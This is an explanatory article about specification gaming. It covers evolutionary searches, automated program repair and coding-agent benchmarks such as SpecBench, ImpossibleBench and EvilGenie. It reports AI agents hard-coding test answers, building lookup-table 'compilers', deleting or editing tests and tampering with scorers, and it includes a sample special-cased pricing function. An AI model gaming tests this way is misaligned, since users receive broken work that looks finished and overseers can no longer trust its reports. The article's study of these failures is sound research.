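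Average velocity sounds like a measure of the whole trial, but it equals the distance between the starting and finishing positions divided by the time. A uniform pole of height h has its centre of mass at h/2. If friction holds the base in place, falling flat moves that centre sideways by h/2, so over a trial of T seconds the pole's average speed is

v = h / (2T)

A 10-metre pole that falls over averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds, and a pole twice as tall averages twice as much. A falling pole needs no joints, muscles or sense of balance. Somersaulting can increase the speed because the fall releases a lot of energy. If all of that energy went into forward motion, the centre of the pole would move at √(gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the pole's height. For the 10-metre pole, that is almost 10 metres per second.

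A longer trial would weaken the exploit, because a creature falls only once but can keep walking. Over 60 seconds, the 10-metre pole would average only 0.08 metres per second. But the search could still produce a taller pole. Sims used a better fix. He let each creature settle before rewarding movement, so a tall body had already fallen when scoring began.

Krčah first scored jumping by the peak height of a creature's centre of gravity, then switched to the peak height of the block that had started lowest. Both scores use the height at a single moment. Under the first score, typical creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres. If the centre of gravity lies halfway up the body, such a jump scores 14.5 centimetres, while a motionless tower 30 centimetres tall scores 15.

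Under the second score, a tower standing still gets zero, but a toppling pole can swing its foot to a height roughly equal to its own length. By that measure, some creatures improved their jumps almost tenfold. If an ordinary jump is 7 centimetres, a pole about 70 centimetres long could match that improvement by toppling.

Both scores are the highest value reached by one point on the body. In a jump, every part of the body is off the ground at the same time, so a third measure could be the maximum height of whichever part is lowest at each moment. A pole that topples with its head on the ground would score zero.

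The block-stacking reward that Krakovna and colleagues describe counted height only while the robot arm was not touching the red block. This safeguard stopped the arm from scoring by holding the block up, but it did not require the block to be at rest. The arm could still have met the condition for an instant by tossing the block into the air. A designer could rule that out by requiring the block to stay at that height.

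Snapshot scoring is most natural in evolutionary algorithms, which usually give each trial a single score. Reinforcement learning can have the same problem, as the block-flipping arm and Hopper's dive show. Liu and colleagues gave their language model a reward of 1 whenever an answer contained the correct final result, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning earned as much as a sound solution. Process rewards are one attempt to check the reasoning itself, but adding up scores for individual steps risks encouraging the model to pad its answer with extra ones.

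A short observation can also make it hard to tell where a result comes from. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, and scored each circuit on 2 milliseconds of its output. Some high-scoring circuits generated no signal of their own. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over those 2 milliseconds to pass for oscillation. A longer recording might have exposed circuits whose signal drifted or stopped, but not those picking up a signal that a computer transmitted steadily all day. Switching the computer off or shielding the circuit would have been a better test.

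## Evolved designs that ignore constraints nobody wrote down

Bird and Layzell's score did not require a circuit to generate its own signal. A rule against radio receivers would have seemed pointless, because an engineer asked to build an oscillator would not submit one. Experts leave out many conditions for this reason. Their colleagues discard unworkable ideas before anyone scores them, so a specification only needs to cover the mistakes colleagues might make. An evolutionary search has only the specification, so it scores the unworkable ideas too.

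Leaving out a condition can never lower the best possible score. If V is the set of designs an expert would accept, and S is the larger set that the written rules allow, then

best score in S ≥ best score in V

because every design in V is also in S. When the highest scorer in S lies outside V, a thorough search returns a useless design with a record score.

### A 20-metre lens and impossible rocks

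Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses. An earlier study using a different kind of optimization algorithm had identified two families of designs as probably optimal. Lehman and colleagues report that the evolved system beat those designs by a factor of two and met all the formal specifications, but that one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

This is a loophole, since a glass block of that size would bend light just as well in a perfect simulation. The fitness function lacked a limit on thickness, which takes one line of code to add. The factor of two is also weak evidence of how good evolution is at designing lenses, because some or all of the gain may come from allowing lenses that nobody would build. A fair comparison would repeat the search with the limit in place.

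Marc Schoenauer encountered a loophole that is harder to close. He was trying to infer underground structure from the echoes of controlled explosions, and his fitness function was a standard geological criterion based on how the waves line up. Evolution produced underground layouts with very high scores, but an expert who examined them found chaotic piles of many-sided rocks and said that nobody with even the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

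Many arrangements of rock can return nearly the same echoes, so a score based on echoes can't distinguish an ordinary layout from an absurd one that fits the recordings equally well. Geologists make that choice from what they know about how rock forms. Adding that knowledge to the score would require a model of geology, which is much harder to build than a limit on the thickness of a lens.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Dharna and colleagues retell an interview with Martin Riedmiller, who helped train an agent to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The agent kept the plasma stable, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers knew about the strain and avoided those coils. The physicists agreed that the agent had found a new strategy and asked the team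 not to use it again. The team removed the coils from the agent's control and retrained it, and it managed without them.

### Atoms in the same place

William Punch worked with physicists to search for new low-energy structures of carbon, similar to the football-shaped buckyball. The fitness function was the energy calculated by the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The genetic algorithm found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught this case.

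Punch's team had the better argument, because real atoms repel each other strongly at short range and a correct model would have given this structure a very poor score. Under the documentation test, the search exploited a bug. The bug looks like an omission from the objective because the physics model and the objective were the same code, so the physicists could not correct one without changing the other.

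A well-tested model can still fail like this. One common formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance r, the Buckingham potential, is

E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

The exponential term represents repulsion and C/r⁶ represents attraction. With suitable constants, the formula works well at the distances normally found between atoms. But as r approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. Physicists who start from sensible structures may never notice this. Punch's collaborators may have used another formula. If its documentation restricted it to normal distances, the model worked as documented, and the missing condition was that the search should stay within that range.

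### When patching works

The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point, and Punch's team ran the search again. It found more structures with very low energy, but these violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria had more success, though it took him several attempts. He was studying how digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to block such improvements to study robustness to mutation separately. His system paused at every mutation and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

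Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The test correctly recorded that they were not replicating and let them through. He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time.

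If ten mutants that each perform a task half the time arise independently and are tested once, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent, and a single survivor can leave many fast-replicating descendants. Ofria's final fix was to track replication rates along each line of descent and remove any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Each time a designer patches an objective, the search moves to the highest-scoring designs that remain. The designer can stop patching when no unacceptable design scores higher than the best acceptable one. If only a few kinds of unacceptable design score that well, and each patch removes one kind completely, a few patches are enough.

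A patch may also be too narrow. With the Buckingham formula, a rule that two atoms cannot occupy the same point still allows them to be a tiny distance apart, where their calculated energy is almost as unrealistic. Or a patch may create a new loophole, as when Krčah's second jumping score eliminated the static towers but rewarded poles that toppled over.

Ofria's last repair worked because it measured replication in the normal environment, which was what he cared about, so an organism could no longer pass by behaving differently during a test. The carbon search had only the faulty model as a source of information about energy, and each patch corrected one known error without showing how many were left. Lehman and colleagues see some value in such failures, because an unacceptable result can prompt experts to state what they had taken for granted.

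### AlphaEvolve and the mathematicians

In some recent evolutionary systems, a language model writes the mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, works on mathematical problems. The user normally supplies the evaluator, the code that runs and scores each new program. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, each evolved program searches for mathematical objects. It runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds.

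The language model also gets the user's description of the problem in ordinary language, and its training data presumably included enough about optics to show that nobody makes lenses 20 metres thick. But the evaluator checks only the constraints written into its code.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. Earlier work with experts inside the company had found that users usually started with a clear mathematical aim but left many details of the problem open. Sometimes the score rose without real progress, for example when a program misled the evaluator by returning an unexpected type of data. One mathematician described a program that defined its own kind of list and redefined its "length". An evaluator that counts the items in such a list gets whatever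 number the program's code returns.

Even a condition that the user does state can fail if the score treats it as a preference. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. The search made little progress because the reward gave no credit for getting close, so the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing missed edges but penalizing them heavily. Suppose the score to be minimized is

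number of hyperplanes + c × number of missed edges

If six hyperplanes slice every edge and five miss two, the scores are 6 and 5 + 2c, where c is the penalty for each missed edge. The complete answer wins only if c is greater than 0.5, or greater than 1 if the five miss only one edge. The participant warned that slicing 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them.

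AlphaEvolve's developers tried to catch such mistakes before a run, since a full experiment can take days and thousands of calls to a language model. They wrote the common causes of reward hacking they had seen into a prompt for a language model, which examined the user's experiment design during setup and flagged known weaknesses. The user could also run the starting program and the evaluator in a short local test and look at pictures of the result.

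Bäuerle and colleagues found the critique effective against common hacks, but new ones still often appeared during the search. One user said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. The prompt listed exploits the developers had already met, but a long run generates tens of thousands of programs and selects any new exploit that scores well. A critic that reads only the setup also has no information about requirements the mathematician has not yet thought of. Many participants therefore started with short runs, looked at what went wrong and rewrote the evaluator before starting a long one. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge limited evidence for how well their tools work, and their study relied mainly on interviews and usage logs.

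### Loopholes and bugs in similar systems

The clearest loophole appears in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes CacheCraft, a system for saving memory in language models. As a model reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token in a cache. CacheCraft evolves rules for choosing which tokens to keep, and scores each rule by how well the model then answers questions. One mutation deleted the code that cut the list of tokens to keep to the permitted size. The rule then kept every token, so the model lost no information and the rule scored very well.

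The evaluator measured the model's answers correctly but did not check how much of the cache was left. Poudel and colleagues added that check and now reject any rule that fails it as invalid, however well the model answers. They therefore do not have to choose a large enough penalty.

They also found a less obvious omission, which was that the tests did not include heavy compression. One rule evolved in tests that discarded only 12 per cent of the cache, and did well there. When they discarded 83 per cent, it fell about 40 points behind existing methods. So they ran the search at that level and gave the search different information about the tokens.

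Alex Novikov gave Dharna and colleagues a list of exploits from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. They also describe two evolutionary systems in which a second model judged the results. ACES generates programming puzzles and tries to cover many combinations of skills. Its language model added comments claiming that simple puzzles needed advanced skills, which misled the judge. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, but it found prompts that made the judge label safe answers as unsafe.

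| System | What the search found | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| CacheCraft | A rule that kept the whole cache | Loophole |
| FunSearch | Complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary decimals | Bug |
| FunSearch | Vectors that were all the same, an edge case for the scoring code | Loophole or bug, depending on whether the code scored them correctly |
| FunSearch | Programs that altered the stored correct answer in memory | Tampering |
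| AlphaEvolve | A list that reported a false length | Tampering |
| ACES | False comments about the skills a puzzle required | Learned-evaluator error |
| Rainbow Teaming | Prompts that made safe answers look unsafe | Learned-evaluator error |

The false list is a borderline case of tampering. Python lets programmers define what length means for a new type of object, so every component worked as documented. But the candidate replaced part of the measurement with its own code, so it counts as tampering even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function.

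Only one of the seven is a clear loophole, so these systems provide weaker evidence for underspecified objectives than a count of "reward hacks" would suggest. Novikov thinks systems that run generated code are particularly prone to hacking, because the code can interfere with the environment that runs it. A lens design is a list of measurements and cannot alter the program that scores it.

Evolution makes a single exploit more damaging. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its trick through the population. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent read the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and bars any suspected hack from becoming a parent. Because the agent reads the evolved programs, it could catch exploits that a check before the run would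 miss. But it is also a learned evaluator, and it can go wrong, as the ACES judge did until its developers hid the comments from it.

Other developers put the effort into the evaluator. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) tells users to design an "unhackable" one by hand and to deal with corner cases in advance. The work this takes seems to depend on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, reports that building and revising the environment took a lot of extra work, and lists unintentional reward hacking among the difficulties.

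### Unwritten assumptions that were wrong

Writing down and enforcing every assumption would be a mistake, because some assumptions are false. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) lists the ability to find new solutions from few human assumptions as a strength of genetic algorithms. It also describes choosing the objective as a crucial and difficult step.

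FunSearch evolved short programs for the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The programs decided which points to add first. Researchers noticed a symmetry in one of them and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. According to Dharna and colleagues, this led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the lower bound on the size of these sets. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. One of its constructions inspired a new paper by the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the study.

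People still did much of the work in some of these successes. CacheCraft's final rule beat the best existing method by 15.4 points in one test at 88 per cent compression, but most of the improvement came from the researchers' decision to change the problem. The starting rule they supplied for the last round of evolution already scored about 91.2, and the search raised that by only about 0.2.

The best example of a program usefully breaking its author's assumption comes from the physicist Mario Krenn. In 2014 he wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments at random and reused the parts that worked. He gave it two crystals, each of which can produce a pair of entangled photons with three possible joint states, and assumed that the limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. The program found an arrangement with ten. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair, but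 in this design either crystal could produce all the photons, and the two possibilities were in quantum superposition. The program rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know and applied it to a more complex kind of entanglement.

Krenn's program could not have found this design if he had required one pair per crystal. A limit on lens thickness, by contrast, excludes only lenses that nobody wants. Before a search, a designer may not know whether an assumption is a real requirement or a habit, so the safest approach is to allow unusual designs and check the results strictly. This is easy for a cap set, because a program can test whether any three points lie on a line. Schoenauer had no such program for his rocks and needed a geologist to look at them.

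## Test suites as incomplete specifications in automated program repair

Programmers usually check software by running it against a test suite, a set of inputs with a check on each output. In automated program repair, where one program fixes bugs in another, the test suite is often the objective. It can leave out part of the goal because its checks are too weak or because it covers too few inputs.

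Sorting a list of numbers shows both problems. A correct output has to meet two conditions:

1. No number is larger than the one after it.
2. The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

| Output for the input 3, 1, 2 | In order | Same numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 2 | No | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |

A test that checks only the order accepts an empty list, which has no neighbouring numbers that could be in the wrong order.

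If the test checks both conditions, only one output is acceptable for each input. But a programmer who knows the test inputs can still write a lookup table that has one line for each test ("if the input is 3, 1, 2, return 1, 2, 3") and returns an empty list for every other input. A lookup table can pass any fixed set of input-output tests without doing the task.

Almost all the programs that pass a test suite may be wrong. Suppose a program should return the median of three digits. Seven tests settle the output for seven of the 1,000 possible inputs and leave ten choices for each of the other 993, so 10⁹⁹³ different functions pass all the tests, and only one of them always returns the median. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, make the general point that someone can always construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but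 not the full one.

Using new random inputs for every run would stop the lookup table from working. Sorting is easy to test this way because a program can check both conditions without knowing the answer in advance. Most software has no such complete check, so somebody has to work out the right output for each test.

### How GenProg works

GenProg, the evolutionary repair program whose candidates slept forever to stay within a time limit, starts with a faulty program and a test suite that includes at least one test the program fails. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe its search:

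1. GenProg runs the tests and uses the results to estimate which parts of the code are likely to contain the bug.
2. It creates a population of random patches, which delete code or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests, and uses a weighted count of the tests passed as the patch's fitness.
4. It selects patches at random, favouring those with higher fitness, then combines and mutates them to make the next generation.
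5. It stops when a patch passes every test or when it runs out of time.

GenProg is unlikely to write a lookup table, because it can only add code the program already contains. It can, however, delete a troublesome feature in a single step.

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's creators, gives an early example. A small web server had a security hole in the code that handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The test suite had five tests of normal use, none of which needed POST. GenProg removed the POST feature. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

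MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order. According to Weimer, adding more tests again led to a better repair.

Checking for missing numbers would have ruled out the empty list, but it would not have stopped the candidate that tampered with its scoring by deleting the files of correct answers. Write-protecting those files would have prevented the deletion, but the test would still have accepted empty lists.

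Weimer suggests checking, for each test, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. The empty-program check would have exposed the weak sorting test.

### How often passing patches are wrong

These anecdotes cannot show how common such failures are, because people remember and retell the strange results. Program repair also has systematic studies, which count the failures among all the patches a method produced.

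In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined all 414 patches from that work. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the bug. Only 110 patches were plausible and only 5 were correct. The correct patches fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

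Their counts also show how GenProg came to accept the other 409 patches.

| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 1% |
| Right output on all test inputs, but still incorrect | 105 | 25% |
| Wrong output, accepted by tests that checked only whether the program reported success | 137 | 33% |
| Wrong output, accepted because of errors in the testing software | 167 | 40% |

The second and third rows are loopholes by the documentation test, because the tests worked as written but had too few inputs or too weak a check. Together they account for 242 patches, or 58 per cent. The fourth row contains patches to the programming language PHP. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the same patched copy of PHP that it was testing. A patch could therefore crash the script, and GenProg's software recorded the crash as a pass. These cases are closer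 to bug exploitation or tampering.

GenProg often produced several patches for the same bug, so the 414 patches are not independent. The results are similar if we count bugs instead. GenProg found a plausible patch for 18 bugs and a correct one for 2.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality, with the same effect as deleting one piece of code or making the program leave a section early. Qi and colleagues explain that such a patch can pass when a safety check wrongly rejects a valid input and the test suite includes that input but no dangerous input that the check should reject. Deleting the check then passes every test. In libtiff, an image library, patches of this kind brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A human programmer with the same tests would be less likely to make this mistake, because she would know what the check was for.

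Qi and colleagues also examined two repair programs that do not use evolution. RSRepair tries patches at random, and 40 of the 44 plausible patches they analysed (91 per cent) were incorrect. AE searches without any randomness, and 24 of its 27 (89 per cent) were incorrect. The rate for GenProg was 95 per cent. They then wrote Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other programs.

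The similar rates suggest that evolution was not the main cause. But the three older programs also made similar kinds of changes to the code, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the patches the programs could generate. GenProg's selection may have had little influence anyway. Most of the bugs caused only one test to fail, so a patch could improve on the original program only by passing that test, and selection could not favor partial fixes.

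### Are the deletions really failures?

In their 2025 retrospective, GenProg's creators, Le Goues and colleagues, defend some of the deletions and argue that requiring a patch to match the developer's own fix is probably too strict. One GenProg patch stopped an attack on the directory server OpenLDAP by removing a faulty loop. This limited request tags, the numbers that identify types of request, to 127, but OpenLDAP defines only 30, so the patch behaves identically to the developer's fix in practice. Another patch closed a security hole in PHP but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When the researchers replayed past requests to a web server, they found no statistically significant effect on the responses.

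Deleting code can be the right repair. For two of the bugs that Kali fixed correctly, the developer had deleted the same code. Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in every incorrect GenProg patch, so they did not count a patch as wrong merely because it differed from the developer's. A patch that removes a feature may still be worth using to stop an attack when nobody is available to write a proper fix.

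### Testing repairs on inputs the search never used

Smith and colleagues measured the same gap automatically. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in an introductory programming course. Each assignment had one test suite written by the instructor and another generated by a program to exercise every branch of a model solution. A repair program could use one suite as its objective, while the other served as held-out tests that played no part in the search.

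The researchers ran GenProg 62,240 times with all or part of the instructor's suite. It found a patch that passed every test it was given in 26 per cent of the runs, and for 60 per cent of the 778 faulty programs in this experiment. The median such patch passed only 75 per cent of the held-out tests. Researchers call this failure on held-out tests overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but predicts new data badly.

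One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers but sometimes returned nothing. With the generated suite as its objective, GenProg added a rule that amounts to this:

> If the second number is smaller than the first, and the first is not equal to the third, return the third.

Only one of the six generated tests had a second number smaller than the first. Its input was 2, 0, 1, and the third number happened to be the median. The patched program therefore passed all six tests, but given 8, 6, 2 it returned 2 instead of 6. It passed one of the instructor's tests that the student's original program had failed, but failed two that the original had passed.

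A patch can also fail a held-out test because it leaves part of the original bug in place, so not every failure is new damage. But when a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. The students' programs were a couple of dozen lines long, and Smith and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to large software. Qi and colleagues studied large programs but had to judge the patches by hand, so the two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses.

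The students overfitted too. They had read the assignment, but while working they could see only how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' final programs and the automatic repairs on the held-out tests.

### What improved the repairs

On the small programs, patches passed more held-out tests when GenProg could use a larger share of the instructor's suite. The instructor's tests also led to much better patches than the generated tests did. Smith and colleagues also tried trimming patches to their essential changes, which made no difference, and letting several patches vote on each output, which helped very little.

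On the large programs, adding tests eliminated the incorrect patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the testing software, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all plausible but incorrect. After they added a test for each of those bugs, GenProg produced no patches. One likely reason is that it could not construct the correct ones. A later repair program, SPR, could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have constructed only 3 of those patches.

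Other researchers generated extra tests automatically. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried this on 224 bugs in Java programs and found that the new tests could change the patch but were not effective at turning an incorrect patch into a correct one. A generator can easily produce new inputs, but it also needs the expected outputs. Taking these from the faulty program protects features that already work but may record the bug as correct behaviour.

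*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) describes a trade-off in which a larger and more varied set of candidate patches can contain more correct ones but make them harder to identify. The tests cannot distinguish correct patches from other plausible ones, since every plausible patch passes all the tests.

Prophet, another repair program, chooses among candidate patches by how closely they resemble successful human patches, using features learned from the revision histories of open-source projects. It produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with 12 for SPR and 2 for GenProg. Most of the improvement over GenProg seems to come from better candidates, since SPR had already reached 12 without learning from human patches. Prophet's total is still far below the 55 repairs first claimed for GenProg.

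*Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) lists later attempts to generate better tests or train models that predict whether a patch is correct. Such a model adds information that the tests lack, though it is another learned evaluator.

Semantics-based repair, which works quite differently from GenProg, turns the tests into logical constraints and solves them to construct a patch. Le, Thung and colleagues found that these patches also overfit, on a set of problems that included the student programs. Le Goues and colleagues report that overfitting is still a major concern in program repair, and that tests remain the usual way to judge patches, including those written by language models.

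## Coding agents that satisfy the tests and not the request

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results. Unlike GenProg, it can easily write a lookup table if it can see the tests.

Suppose a user asks for a function that prices a parcel at £3 plus £2 per kilogram. One test expects 7 for a 2-kilogram parcel, and another expects 23 for a 10-kilogram parcel. An agent could write:

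```python
def price(kilograms):
    if kilograms == 2:
        return 7
    if kilograms == 10:
        return 23
    return 0
```

This passes both tests, but a 5-kilogram parcel costs nothing instead of £13. Special-casing, or writing code that gives the right output only for the inputs the tests use, is a loophole like GenProg's empty list.

An agent can also tamper with the scorer by changing a test, its expected result, or how the software reports passes and failures. The user sees the same list of passes whether the agent tampers or special-cases the tests, and many studies count both as reward hacking. They need different fixes, because an agent that can't edit read-only test files can still special-case the tests.

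### What hidden tests reveal

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. They ranged from a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference solution is about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Each task comes with a written specification and two test suites. On average, 59 visible tests check features one at a time, and 93 held-out tests check combinations of them. For a database, separate visible tests check that a query can join two tables, group rows or filter the groups, while one held-out test may require a single query to do all of this. The specification calls for such combinations, and the reference solution passes both suites. The measure is

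gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

An agent that passes every visible test and 35 per cent of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 points.

The study included about 2,000 runs of three agents: Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode running several models, including DeepSeek and Qwen models. In each run, a separate search program had the agent revise its code repeatedly and selected which version to keep.

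The agents generally passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the length of the task. The 90th-percentile gap across runs rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length was only a rough predictor of the gap, with an R² of 0.21. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps. Even so, Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies that Zhao and colleagues tried.

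The clearest case of special-casing came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" then looked up each program and reproduced the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search program ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup table over the compiler. The language model wrote the exploit, but the selection step made it the final answer, much as in evolutionary systems.

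Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare, so very little of the gap seems to come from tampering. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but could not group rows by a column from a joined table. This is still a loophole in the objective, since the database got full marks without meeting the specification.

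But a large gap doesn't prove that the agent was aiming just to pass the tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a small model, Qwen 3 4B, that often missed unusual cases even when it tried to solve problems honestly. Its code passed the thin tests and failed the fuller ones, so the model appeared to exploit inadequate test coverage very often.

One SpecBench experiment helps to show whether an agent's failures come from a lack of ability or a lack of incentive. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently do much of the work once the objective rewarded it. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points because the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set of tests. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. The database result is imprecise because that task has only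 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points.

Human supervision doesn't close the gap either. Under continuous supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed the GCC torture suite, a standard set of over 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that declares the same variable twice, and the torture suite had not tested for this kind of error.

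The resulting gap of 14.5 points probably understates the omission, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite. If the compiler passed all 150, it failed about a third of the other 149.

An earlier version of the study measured reward hacking differently, so its figures are not comparable. For attempts to speed up small programs for graphics processors, the visible score was the speed of the program alone, and the real score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The earlier version counted an attempt as reward hacking whenever the visible score improved and the real score did not, which happened in 73.8 per cent of these attempts. This count probably includes some honest work, because a genuine improvement to one small program may make no measurable difference to training speed.

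### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a different design to avoid mistaking weak models for dishonest ones. It alters tests in existing benchmarks so that they conflict with the written request. For example, the request might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. A correct solution fails, so an agent can pass only by departing from the request.

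Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more often. Kellogg (2025) describes a chart with cheating rates of 76 per cent for GPT-5, 70 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 54 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. The chart does not identify the set of tasks, and all three models are now more than a year old.

This trend doesn't necessarily contradict SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps. A better programmer can pass both SpecBench suites honestly, but an impossible task has no honest solution, so extra ability can only help an agent satisfy the altered tests.

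An agent can pass ImpossibleBench by special-casing or by tampering, and the pass rate alone does not separate the two. The paper's opening example is an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug. Some passes may not be gaming at all. A user who gives contradictory instructions might have changed the tests last and forgotten to update the request, so an agent that follows the tests may have guessed wrong about which to follow. That explanation is less convincing when the agent writes a function that handles every prime correctly except 7.

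*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* raises another objection, that real users rarely set impossible tasks, and reports similar behaviour on GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to make existing software run faster. These tasks can be solved honestly, but leading models still fitted their code to the inputs used in testing, removed features to save time, and exploited the software that measured the results. The first two are loopholes if the tests run as designed, and the third may be tampering.

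### Benchmarks that count several kinds of exploit

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents solvable problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and made it easy to cheat by hard-coding the test answers or editing the test files. They looked for cheating with held-out tests, a language model that judged each solution, and a check for edited test files. The file check can't detect hard-coded answers, but the other two methods should.

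The researchers observed explicit reward hacking by Codex, running GPT-5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, also showed what they call misaligned behaviour. Their headline findings do not separate loopholes from tampering.

The judge worked very well on unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. These results may not hold for less obvious exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite a separate collection of 517 agent runs covering 54 kinds of hack, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63 per cent.

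Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as searching server logs or preparing data and training a small model on it. Each job could be done honestly, but the environment also contained shortcuts. Thaman identified exploitative runs from logs of every command and file access, and scored correctness separately, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

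Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but learned mainly from examples after pretraining, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the difference, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

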